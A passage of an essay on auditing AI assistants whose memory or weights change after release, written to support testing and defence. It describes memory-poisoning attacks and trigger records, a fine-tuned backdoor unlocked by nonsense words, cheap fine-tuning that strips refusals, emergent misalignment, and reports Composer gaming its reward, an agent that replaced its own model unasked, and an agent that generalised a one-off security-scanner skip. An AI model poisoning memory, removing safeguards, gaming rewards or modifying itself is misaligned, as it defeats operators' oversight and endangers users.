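An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the memory store. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment that planted records using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. The effect of planted records varies widely. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds: open instructions to do something else, invented accounts of past experience, and records that do nothing until a particular subject comes up. With no defence, these attacks succeeded 47%, 48% and 77% of the time respectively on one benchmark, but only 22–23% of the time on another.

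*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports a more encouraging test, in which engineers planted records that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the records. But these were probably the easiest false records to catch, since each one conflicted with something the agent could look up. Checking a record against the code shows whether it is accurate, not whether following it is safe. For example, "This team logs full requests" would pass in any repository where the team does so, even if doing so is unsafe.

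Auditors also have few existing tests to use. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, also found less coverage of persistent and long-term threats in the studies they selected. However, Pan and colleagues used a newer benchmark of planted records, so coverage is improving, at least for deliberate corruption.

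### Testing with empty, realistic and hostile memory

An auditor can run the same requests with three kinds of memory. Empty memory gives the baseline. Realistic memory comes, with users' consent, from instances that have been in use for months. For hostile memory, the auditor adds false or manipulative records to a copy of the realistic memory in a closed test environment. The hostile test should include questions about events that never happened, because a model may also confirm memories that aren't in its store, which *OP-Bench* (2026) calls memory-level sycophancy.

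Realistic memory is the hardest to obtain before release. GitHub's engineers let agents fill a memory store by working through old tasks, including many from abandoned code branches to make the memory messy. This improved the precision of Copilot's code reviews by 3% and their recall by 4%. Those gains are evidence that the memory was useful, but not that it was safe. Auditors can also simulate long histories, but the essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that imitating the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work is much harder than matching the amount of text.

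Each test should start from the same snapshot, and the tests must not write to it, or the hundredth request will run against a different memory from the first. Anthropic's agent stores have a read-only setting that prevents such writes. Besides the notes, the snapshot should include the search index, the retrieval settings, the system prompt, the date (if the search favours recent records) and any connected files or email. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat never updates memory, and the user can choose whether it draws on existing memories, so an auditor can test with and without them from one account. The "unpersonalized" option may not exclude all context, though, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may still use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations. This could particularly affect tests of dangerous requests.

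Suppose an auditor tests a bank's coding assistant with 200 requests and allows at most 3 answers with insecure code. With empty memory, the assistant gives 2 insecure answers and passes. With a snapshot of its memory taken after six months of use at the bank, it gives 14 and fails. One request produces insecure code both times, one only with empty memory, and 13 only with the bank's memory. If memory made no difference, each of the 14 requests with differing results would be equally likely to produce insecure code under either condition. The chance that at least 13 of them would do so only with the bank's memory is 15/2¹⁴, or about 1 in 1,100.

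### Finding the record responsible

The next step is to find which records caused a failure. Pan and colleagues restore the agent to the moment before a bad action, with the same history, files and random seed. They rewrite one retrieved record to remove any suspect instruction while keeping its useful facts. Then they let the agent continue and compare the result with the original. If the harm disappears, the record was probably a cause. Deleting the whole record would be a cruder test, because the agent might behave differently just because it lacked information.

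They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. With four retrieved records, this takes about 15 continuations per action, which is too slow for a live service, so they trained a smaller model to predict the results. With its warnings, the earlier attacks succeeded only about 3–6% of the time on the same two benchmarks. The smaller model is much less reliable at identifying which records are to blame. On the hardest detection benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of records were harmful. The smaller model caught 55% of them at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless records. Out of 1,000 records, it would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. An auditor could use it to decide which records to test first, but should then test them by rerunning the agent.

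In the bank's case, one of the failures is a login page that writes passwords to a log file. The software retrieved four notes for that request. Note A says that the team logged full requests to fix the payment service in March. Note B is a machine-written summary which says that the team logs full requests. The other two cover naming style and how to run the tests. The auditor runs the request 20 times with each combination:

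| Notes in the context | Insecure answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All four | 12 |
| None | 0 |
| All except A | 11 |
| All except B | 12 |
| All except A and B | 0 |
| A alone | 9 |
| B alone | 11 |

An auditor who removes one note at a time would see no effect from removing A or B, because either note alone is enough to cause the failure. Adding one note at a time to an empty memory reveals both. Other failures require two notes together. If a note about logging does harm only alongside a note that the user dislikes warnings, removing either one cures the failure, but adding either one alone does not cause it. So an auditor should try both removing and adding notes. Pan and colleagues change only one record at a time and acknowledge that they miss such interactions. Testing every combination of four notes takes 16 sets of runs, but 20 notes have more than a million combinations.

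### Testing deletion and rollback

If the bank deletes note A, note B is still there. To test whether deletion works, an auditor can give an instance a harmless, distinctive fact, such as an odd name for a test server, and keep using the instance long enough for the fact to reach any summaries. The auditor then deletes the fact with the controls an ordinary user has and asks for work in which it would matter, because an assistant may stop mentioning something and still act on it. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. Full removal can mean deleting the saved memory, the original chat and any files that contain the fact, correcting the summary, and disconnecting apps. The auditor should repeat the test some days later, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through the system.

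Rollback means returning the whole store to an earlier snapshot. Anthropic's agent stores have no single command for this, so the operator has to retrieve old versions and write them back. Old versions may disappear after 30 days, except for recent versions of records still in use. If a bad record from March causes a failure noticed in September, the March store may no longer exist unless the operator exported it. An auditor should ask the operator to restore an old snapshot and then run the original tests on it.

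A rollback to March would also erase six months of useful notes, and it wouldn't change any code the assistant had already written. If that code still logs passwords, an agent that studies the repository could learn the same habit again, and a check of its citations would find that the code supports it. The bank would have to fix the code as well as the memory.

### Memory shared between instances

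Instances that share a memory behave more alike than instances with private memories, at least on the subjects the shared memory covers. Suppose 5,000 instances read one store, each gets two requests a week about logging, and a bad record makes 5% of those answers insecure. The record causes about 500 failures a week. In one user's private store, the same record would cause about one failure every ten weeks. A single correction fixes the shared store for everyone, but until then the failures are correlated, as they are among copies with the same flaw.

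An auditor should also count how many memory stores a sample covers. If 5,000 instances use 50 shared stores, testing 200 instances that all use the same five stores gives evidence about only five memories. An auditor using two-stage sampling should therefore sample stores first, then instances within each selected store.

Expiry dates don't necessarily remove a bad record. Copilot may restart its 28-day timer when an agent checks a record and uses it, so a bad record that agents use often can outlast a correct one that nobody needs. Records can also move between stores, since an agent built on Anthropic's system can have up to eight attached and could copy a note from one into another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that goals and values could spread from one instance to others in this way. Its cases are less direct, and involve chatbots persuading people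 to copy text between chats. The spread of values through shared memory is therefore a plausible risk, with little evidence for or against it.

An auditor can easily test how ordinary facts spread by planting a harmless marker from one account and checking which other accounts can retrieve it after a day, a week and a month. Operators can limit the spread by restricting who may write to memory. GitHub lets Copilot create repository facts only from the work of people allowed to change the code. Anthropic recommends attaching shared reference material as read-only, which prevents one faulty session from altering it for the others.

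### How much reading the memory helps

Memory stored as text is much easier to audit because a person can read a note, search for others like it, correct it and rerun a test within minutes. But one of Anthropic's agent memory stores can hold 10,000 records, so a session with eight stores could draw on 80,000. At 30 seconds per record, one person would need about 670 hours to read them all.

AI can read faster, but not reliably enough to replace tests. Given a few worked examples, Claude Opus 5 found 40% of the harmful records on Pan and colleagues' hardest benchmark, while their specialised predictor found 55% at the same rate of false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97–98% of memory-induced failures in the two simulated offices, but its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms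 were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without memory, but would be exhausting if a person had to review each one.

Privacy also limits what an auditor can read. In organisations that use Claude, owners can't open a member's memories in the app, although the organisation's data exports include them. The memories may describe colleagues or customers who never agreed to an audit. An auditor can often avoid this problem by running the tests inside the customer's own systems and taking away only the number of failures and the text of any records that caused them.

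An auditor who read every stored record would still miss some failures. In the experiment with exposed credentials, the added conversations were all harmless, so a reviewer would have had no reason to remove any of them. To detect this effect, the auditor has to run the same requests with the whole store and with smaller versions of it. If failures rise with the store's size no matter which records the auditor leaves out, deleting individual records won't solve the problem, and the operator needs to limit how much memory reaches the model.

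## Auditing models whose weights change after release

Suppose the bank fine-tunes the coding assistant on six months of code its programmers accepted, instead of keeping notes about their work. The assistant may pick up the same habit of writing passwords to a log file, but there is no note to find and delete. The training may also have changed how it answers unrelated requests, including requests for malware. So an auditor has to treat the fine-tuned assistant (the child) as a new model and compare it with the audited one (the parent).

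### Who changes the weights, and who can see it

| | A customer's fine-tune | Central retraining on user data | Learning by each instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | The customer picks the data; the provider or the customer runs the training | The provider | The update rule, with nobody approving each change |
| Who can see it | The customer sees the data; whoever runs the training has the weights | The provider; customers may get no notice | Perhaps nobody, unless the operator keeps logs |
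| How many variants | One or a few per job | One at a time, but up to about 1,750 a year for Composer | Up to one per instance |

With a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and gets access to a new model, but the provider keeps the weights, so the customer can't inspect them. The provider can inspect them but doesn't know what the customer wants the model for. If the customer instead downloads an open-weights model (one whose weights the developer publishes) and trains it privately, the developer may never learn that the new model exists.

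In central retraining, the reward determines what the model learns. For Cursor's Tab model, Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with 0.75 points for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when *p* is below 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before. The real reward also took account of a suggestion's size, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention security as part of it, so a suggestion with an exploitable bug would still be rewarded if the programmer accepted it.

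Composer learned two tricks this way. The company at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second trick through monitoring and changed the reward. They argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since a user who gets no code will complain. That seems right for this kind of failure, but much less so for an insecure edit that works, because the user may not notice the problem.

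*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that Grok Build, formerly Cursor, has a rebuilt agent architecture. An auditor should therefore ask how often the company now retrains each model.

Models whose instances each learn separately are still mostly prototypes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that adjusts its own weights in response to surprising input. The largest version its developers tested had 760 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Giving each user separate weights would also raise costs, because servers are efficient when they run many users' requests through the same weights at once. According to the essay, the first uses will probably be updates that many users share, or custom checkpoints for companies that can pay for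 them. If so, auditors will encounter thousands of company-specific variants before a million personal ones.

In all three cases, someone meant the weights to change. But *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that replaced the open-weights model it ran on without being asked to. An auditor should therefore check that a "frozen" model is actually frozen.

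### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed the problem on a commercial service. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and for a small Llama 2 model it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Someone who wanted to remove the safeguards could raise the share much further with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

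Those models are long out of date, but the effect persists in newer ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, their adapter has about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million.

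| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | General knowledge score: before / 100 / 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full | 6% / 75% / 71% | 69% / 55% / 28% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6% / 2% / 45% | 69% / 68% / 65% |
| Qwen 2.5, full | 7% / 64% / 58% | 74% / 70% / 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 7% / 5% / 9% | 74% / 74% / 72% |

After full fine-tuning, Llama's knowledge score fell enough that a customer would probably notice something wrong. A Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying. It lost about three points of general knowledge, which a customer might well accept, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 45%. A customer who ran only task tests would have no reason to hold it back.

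A better safety score before fine-tuning also did not guarantee a better one afterwards. Guo and colleagues gave some models extra training on 256 refusals, which reduced their compliance with harmful requests to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Llama model with this extra training complied with 85.7% of harmful requests, more than the one without it. With about 10,000 refusals instead of 256, the figure fell only to 59.6%.

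Filtering the training data is a weak defence. As *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, toxicity detectors can catch explicitly harmful examples but can miss harmless ones that weaken safety. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. This cut harmful compliance in one model from 83% to 54%, which is still far too high.

Mixing safety examples into the data works better, but it doesn't always remove the problem. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%. Guo and colleagues instead trained on safety examples after fine-tuning. Ten were enough to return the models to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and it took 50 after a fine-tune on 5,000 harmless examples. This repair needs little data, but it produces another new model, which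 the auditor should test on kinds of harmful request that the repair examples didn't cover.

### Why a small update can have large effects

Training a model on one task changes weights that many other tasks use, so training it to write Python can also change which requests it refuses. How much performance on the other tasks drops depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

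Let Δ be the change in the weights, written as one long list of numbers. If Δ is small, the shift in the model's answers to a set of prompts is approximately

½ Δᵀ*F*Δ

The shift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the answers are to a change in each direction. For an update of length *d* in a direction with sensitivity λ, the formula reduces to ½λ*d*². If refusals are 10,000 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, two updates of the same length can differ 10,000-fold in their effect on refusals, so limiting the size of an update does not limit its effect.

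Guo and colleagues measured these sensitivities. In the original model, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but recognising one no longer leads it to refuse.

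One of their tests copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. I would not read much into that number, because the last layer's activations almost determine the next word anyway. The simple repairs are better evidence that the underlying distinction survived fine-tuning, because a model that had lost it couldn't recover it from a brief apology. Starting the answer with words like "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without any training.

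A small shift can also have a large effect because a refusal is close to all-or-nothing. Suppose a model always picks the option with the higher score, and its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by 0.5 on each of a thousand different harmful requests. An update that shifts the balance by 0.6 toward complying would make the model comply with all of them.

### Emergent misalignment

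Fine-tuning on harmless data mostly weakens refusals, but data with one narrow fault can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and on unrelated questions it began to express a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. This is a concern for a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own repository, since old repositories contain plenty of insecure code.

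The size of the effect depends a lot on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reran the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each open model on either secure or insecure code, with two random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and an AI judge scored the results from 0 to 10.

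GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and a Qwen model with 235 billion did so on both seeds. Three more did so on one seed. This low count is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the models that did not become misaligned were much smaller than the ones companies sell as their best.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment at that point. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early is good advice for a one-off fine-tune, but a model that retrains on users' reactions every few hours has no last step, so it isn't clear where its operator would stop.

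Their comparison also differs from the one an auditor needs. They count a model as misaligned if fine-tuning on insecure code made it significantly worse than fine-tuning on secure code did, which leaves out any harm that fine-tuning does in general. A customer is exposed to both kinds of harm, so the auditor should compare the fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from.

Narrow fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also trigger emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of out-of-domain prompts after fine-tuning on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that some of it may come from such artefacts. Even if it does, a bank's data will also contain artefacts,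 and nobody will have removed them.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. An auditor who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether an assistant has become deceptive or rude, and those problems need different decisions.

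### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

An auditor who reads the training data may miss a trait that the data will pass on to the model. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, produces data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the lists then acquires the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this effect, saw it when the teacher and student had the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights were independent.

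Shared starting weights make a teacher's preference more likely to transfer to a student, but they aren't required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested thousands of teacher–student pairs of small models with 160 million weights. They counted a transfer when the student's preference for the teacher's favored animal exceeded that of every student in a comparison group taught by an unbiased teacher. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs when both came from the same model, and the median rise among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a median rise of less than one point.

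A million coding assistants that learn separately all start from the same model, and traits transfer most easily between models with a shared origin. If one instance's output ends up in another's training data, for example through a shared repository, a trait could spread even if the text contains nothing a filter would flag.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a serious dissenting result: the effect rises and then falls with the size of the adapter, and disappears with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning, but only in their very small model. Even if the effect occurs only with adapters, it matters to auditors because some fine-tuning services sell them. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can vanish when the test omits the system prompt used in training, so the auditor should test the child with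 the prompts from its training as well as those it will receive in use.

The auditor also shouldn't test only for the teacher's known trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied traits including 30 colour preferences, and found that a teacher with one preference sometimes strengthened a different preference in the student more than its own. Traits don't seem to keep growing stronger, at least over several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through lines of models, each trained on the output of the last, and found that they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which someone would probably notice.

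### Agents that turn experience into new habits

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents that update their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures from experience. It cites experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made web agents and embodied agents (which act in a physical or simulated space) less safe.

Their main idea is that a legitimate piece of experience can become dangerous when it is applied more widely. Suppose a programmer at the bank tells the assistant to skip the security scanner for one urgent fix. The assistant saves a note about this and later condenses several notes into a rule, "skip the scanner for urgent fixes", which it writes into a deployment script. Logs from the script's deployments then become training data for an adapter. Nobody gave a harmful instruction, but an exception one person allowed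 once now applies to everyone.

Chen and colleagues describe the update as separate steps: the agent acts, gets feedback, proposes changes to itself, selects one and commits it. Agents tend to select changes that worked, but a shortcut's success doesn't authorize the agent to use it everywhere. An auditor can check whether the agent uses any criterion besides usefulness to choose which changes to keep, and whether the log records each step.

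Proving that an agent has recovered is harder than proving that it has a problem, since one successful attack is enough to show a weakness. To show that the scanner rule is gone, the operator has to deal with the note, the rule, the script and the adapter, then let the agent resume learning and check that the behavior doesn't come back. Chen and colleagues found little published evidence on repairs of this kind.

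### Recording and testing a changed model

The auditor first needs to know which model the child came from and how it was trained. The record should identify the parent by its hash and include the training data and the update rule, with the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of passes through the data, the adapter settings and the random seed. The parent may also have a parent. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and was trained further on data with an emphasis on code, then with large-scale reinforcement learning. Weaknesses can pass from parent to child, as the earlier discussion of fine-tuned models showed. Verifying that the record is true requires the replay or attested hardware already described.

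Then the auditor reruns the original safety tests along with the task tests. They should break down the results by category, because Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in some categories, including malware and fraud, more consistently than in others. Their benchmark had 30 requests in each of 11 categories. If the child starts complying with 5 of the 30 malware requests and nothing else changes, the overall compliance rate rises by only about 1.5 percentage points, which an auditor could easily dismiss.

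Standard tests may miss a weakness that someone hid on purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three nonsense words. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them. An auditor who doesn't trust whoever supplied the fine-tuning data should also search for such triggers.

To compare parent and child, the auditor sends both the same requests. Let *b* be the number on which only the child fails, *c* the number on which only the parent fails, and *n* the total. The child's failure rate is higher by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the standard error of that difference is approximately

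√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose the bank allows the failure rate to rise by at most one percentage point. On 500 requests, both models fail on 4, only the child fails on 5, and only the parent fails on 2. The rise is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.53, so the 95% upper bound is 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.53, or about 1.5 points. The auditor hasn't ruled out a rise of more than one point, so the child shouldn't pass yet, although many reports would call it safe because the difference isn't statistically significant. If the same proportions held over 2,500 requests, the bound would fall just below one point. The child would then be measurably worse than its parent but still acceptable under the bank's rule. That seems to me a sounder basis for approval than a small test that found no significant difference.

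When a model is retrained frequently, the provider should compare each candidate with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully audited version. If the share of harmful requests that Composer complies with rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version, no test of a reasonable size will detect the difference between one version and the next. After 100 versions, which could take three weeks, the share will have risen by ten points.

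### Repeating over seeds

The random seed can change a fine-tuned model's safety score, even though it affects details of training that seem unimportant, such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by fine-tuning small Llama and Mistral models on harmless data, with five seeds each, and testing 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Both scores are very bad, but with a pass mark between them, one model would have passed and the other failed. Some of the gap came from randomness in the answers.

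Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, and its safety fell far less. So most of the loss in safety comes from the content or format of the new data, and little from the fine-tuning process itself. This is mildly encouraging for Composer, which learns from its own output, although the reward pushes it away from what it would otherwise have written.

The number of seeds an auditor should test depends on whether the finding is about one model or a training recipe. If the bank will use one particular child model, the auditor should test that model, and better scores from four others trained with different seeds don't make up for a bad result. If the bank will retrain every month with the same recipe, the finding is about the recipe, and the auditor should test several seeds. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned on one seed out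 of two. If half of all runs go wrong, a single run will look fine half the time, while five runs will all look fine about 3% of the time.

If an updated model is rejected, its developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain at a lower learning rate, or add a round of safety training. Each option produces a new version that needs the same tests. Outsiders have no access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, but Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of its misalignment by cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value, while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. Because some misalignment remained, the retrained model would still need testing.

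### What internal comparisons can add

An auditor with access to the weights can also compare the two models' activations. The usual method is to run the same prompts through both, subtract the parent's activations from the child's, and look for a pattern in the differences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* uses a version of this for inherited traits. It takes the average difference in activations between the teacher and the base model as a direction, then measures how far the student has moved along it. In principle, this could flag a trait that the test questions did not bring out.

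In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the parent's activations on a test question, measured before any fine-tuning, could predict how misaligned the child's answer would be. An auditor with a limited budget could use such predictions to decide which questions to ask most often.

But these methods aren't reliable enough to approve a model. *An Emergent Mirage* found that warning signs in the adapters' weights and training signals didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. An auditor also has to know which direction to look in, which may not be known for a new kind of fault. A large internal difference is a good reason to test further, but a small one proves little, for the same reason that a small change in the weights does.

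### Bounded and readable updates

How much of this work is feasible depends on the kind of learning the operator allows. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes updates by how far they can take an agent from the version that passed its tests, and by whether people can read them. An update process is unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the tested version. Both properties are matters of degree, and they don't always go together:

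| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A memory of at most 50 short notes | An adapter that the operator discards every week |
| Unbounded | A library of written procedures that grows without limit | Weights that keep changing with every day's work |

Discarding the adapter in the table limits how long the assistant can drift, but a week may still be long enough to ruin its refusals, since just 100 examples did this to some models. A useful limit has to apply to behaviour, for example by returning the assistant to its tested version whenever it fails a fixed set of safety requests.

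Opaque, unbounded learning also means that safety training and testing no longer come last. So far, developers have been able to choose the final training data and then check the result. An agent that learns on the job gets its final training from the job, which may reward the wrong things, just as billable hours can tempt people to exaggerate the time they worked. Harmful data is also harder to catch, because a fine-tuning service can scan a whole dataset before training starts, but an attacker could feed a learning agent harmful examples one at a time over several months.

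The essay suggests some partial remedies, such as withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output it came from, or giving the agent a little safety training every day before putting it back to work. The essay considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release opaque, unbounded learners to the public. It expects companies to keep such agents mostly in-house and sell tested snapshots, so auditors could work much as they do now. It is less confident that this would last if open-source developers released such learners and the gap in ability turned out to be large.

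The same series of posts includes a survey of AI safety researchers, which published answers from nine people, not all of whom answered every question. Its organisers call it low-effort, and the sample is far too small to settle anything. Five of seven thought the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years was below 50%. But four of six thought the first transformative AI systems, those able to do most of the world's paid work, would more likely than not learn continually. Eight of nine expected continually learning agents to reflect on their own goals, though only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative agents significantly. Everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities for malicious fine-tuning.

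One respondent gave widespread agents a 40% chance, but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another suspected that AI companies' internal systems already share a lot of state through codebases and files of saved skills. If either is right, the first systems of this kind to need an audit will be ones customers can't see.

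## Testing the learning process before release

An auditor can't test a million coding assistants that each learn separately, but they all start from the same model and share one update rule. Before release, the auditor can run that rule on many simulated users and see what kinds of assistant it produces. Because the finding is about the rule, it can extend to instances that nobody has examined.

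### From simulated histories to forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues want such a test to map the behaviour that instances can reach, with the probability of reaching each part of it in ordinary use or under attack. They also want it to forecast how a particular instance's behaviour will change. The map and the forecast both rely on a behavioural profile, a set of measured capabilities (what the system can do, such as finding an exploitable bug) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing to write malware). A profile is much smaller than the internal state *z*, and auditors can compare profiles across systems with different designs.

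The test takes place in a sandbox, an environment closed off from real users:

1. The auditor generates experience. The inputs can be written in advance, come from other models that play users and react to the answers, or be tasks that the system picks for itself.
2. The system gets feedback from fixed rules, from the simulated users or from its own reflection, and learns from it as it would after release.
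3. At regular intervals the auditor pauses learning, so that the tests leave no trace, and measures the profile.
4. Learning resumes, and the cycle repeats until the history is long enough.
5. The auditor uses the results to train a predictive monitor. Each training example pairs an instance's state and the experience that followed with the profile measured afterwards.

Simulated users matter because an instance's answers affect the messages it receives next. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed prepared messages to their office agents, so a bad answer could enter the memory but couldn't change the next message. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a model plays a biased user who reacts to each answer with feedback that reinforces unsafe patterns, and the answer goes into the memory for the next round. However, three rounds are too few to find out where the process ends.

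### A worked design and its cost

Suppose the auditor defines ten types of programmer, such as security researchers, bank developers and students, and simulates 60 histories for each. A history covers six months and 615 sessions of ten requests each. That length is the middle of three used in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark that simulates users over weeks to months. At the end of every month, the auditor pauses learning and runs 300 tests.

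| Part of the work | Calculation | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Release audit | One model, 3,000 tests | 3,000 |
| Generating the histories | 10 types × 60 histories × 615 sessions × 10 requests | 3,690,000 |
| Testing at checkpoints | 10 types × 60 histories × 6 checkpoints × 300 tests | 1,080,000 |
| Total | | 4,773,000 |

The total is about 1,600 times the release audit, before counting the models that play the programmers and grade the answers. That is still less than half a day of real traffic for a million assistants that each handle ten requests a day, so a large provider could run the tests more easily than an outside auditor could. Staff time may be the tighter limit. If 2% of the test answers each need two minutes of human review, the review takes 720 hours. Each new base model or update rule requires repeating all the tests.

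With 300 tests, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching an instance that fails on 1% of requests. If none of a type's 60 histories goes bad, the zero-failure bound on the share that would go bad is about 5%. With 100,000 real users of that type, up to about 5,000 could still end up with a bad assistant. Lowering that number much requires more histories, since extra tests at each checkpoint have little effect on it. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 histories per type and about 240 million requests in all. Cutting the tests from 300 to 100 would save only 15% of the original total, because most of the requests are used to generate the histories.

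Testing only one history per type would require far less testing but could be very misleading. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) ran the same memory system on the same hard tasks with three random seeds, and the system scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75. Each history also needs a comparison instance that receives the same tasks but doesn't learn, since scores can fall for reasons other than learning.

### What long experiments have found

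*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this design. The agents traded in simulated markets and saved memories or written skills while the base model stayed fixed. The benchmark has 1,800 ordered streams of tasks, each with five chances to learn. Lin and colleagues froze a copy of the agent's saved memories or skills before the first chance and after each one, and tested every copy on tasks it couldn't learn from.

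In some streams the agent learned about one kind of market and then three others, and the researchers checked whether it had got worse at the first. An agent that learned nothing scored lower the second time on 23.6% of paths. A method called SkillOpt scored lower on 20.8%, but its average loss on those paths was 5.63 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 3.11 for the agent that didn't learn. An auditor who only counted declines would have ranked SkillOpt as safer. These are trading scores, but a similar pattern in refusals would mean that a few assistants had become much worse at refusing while many others had not.

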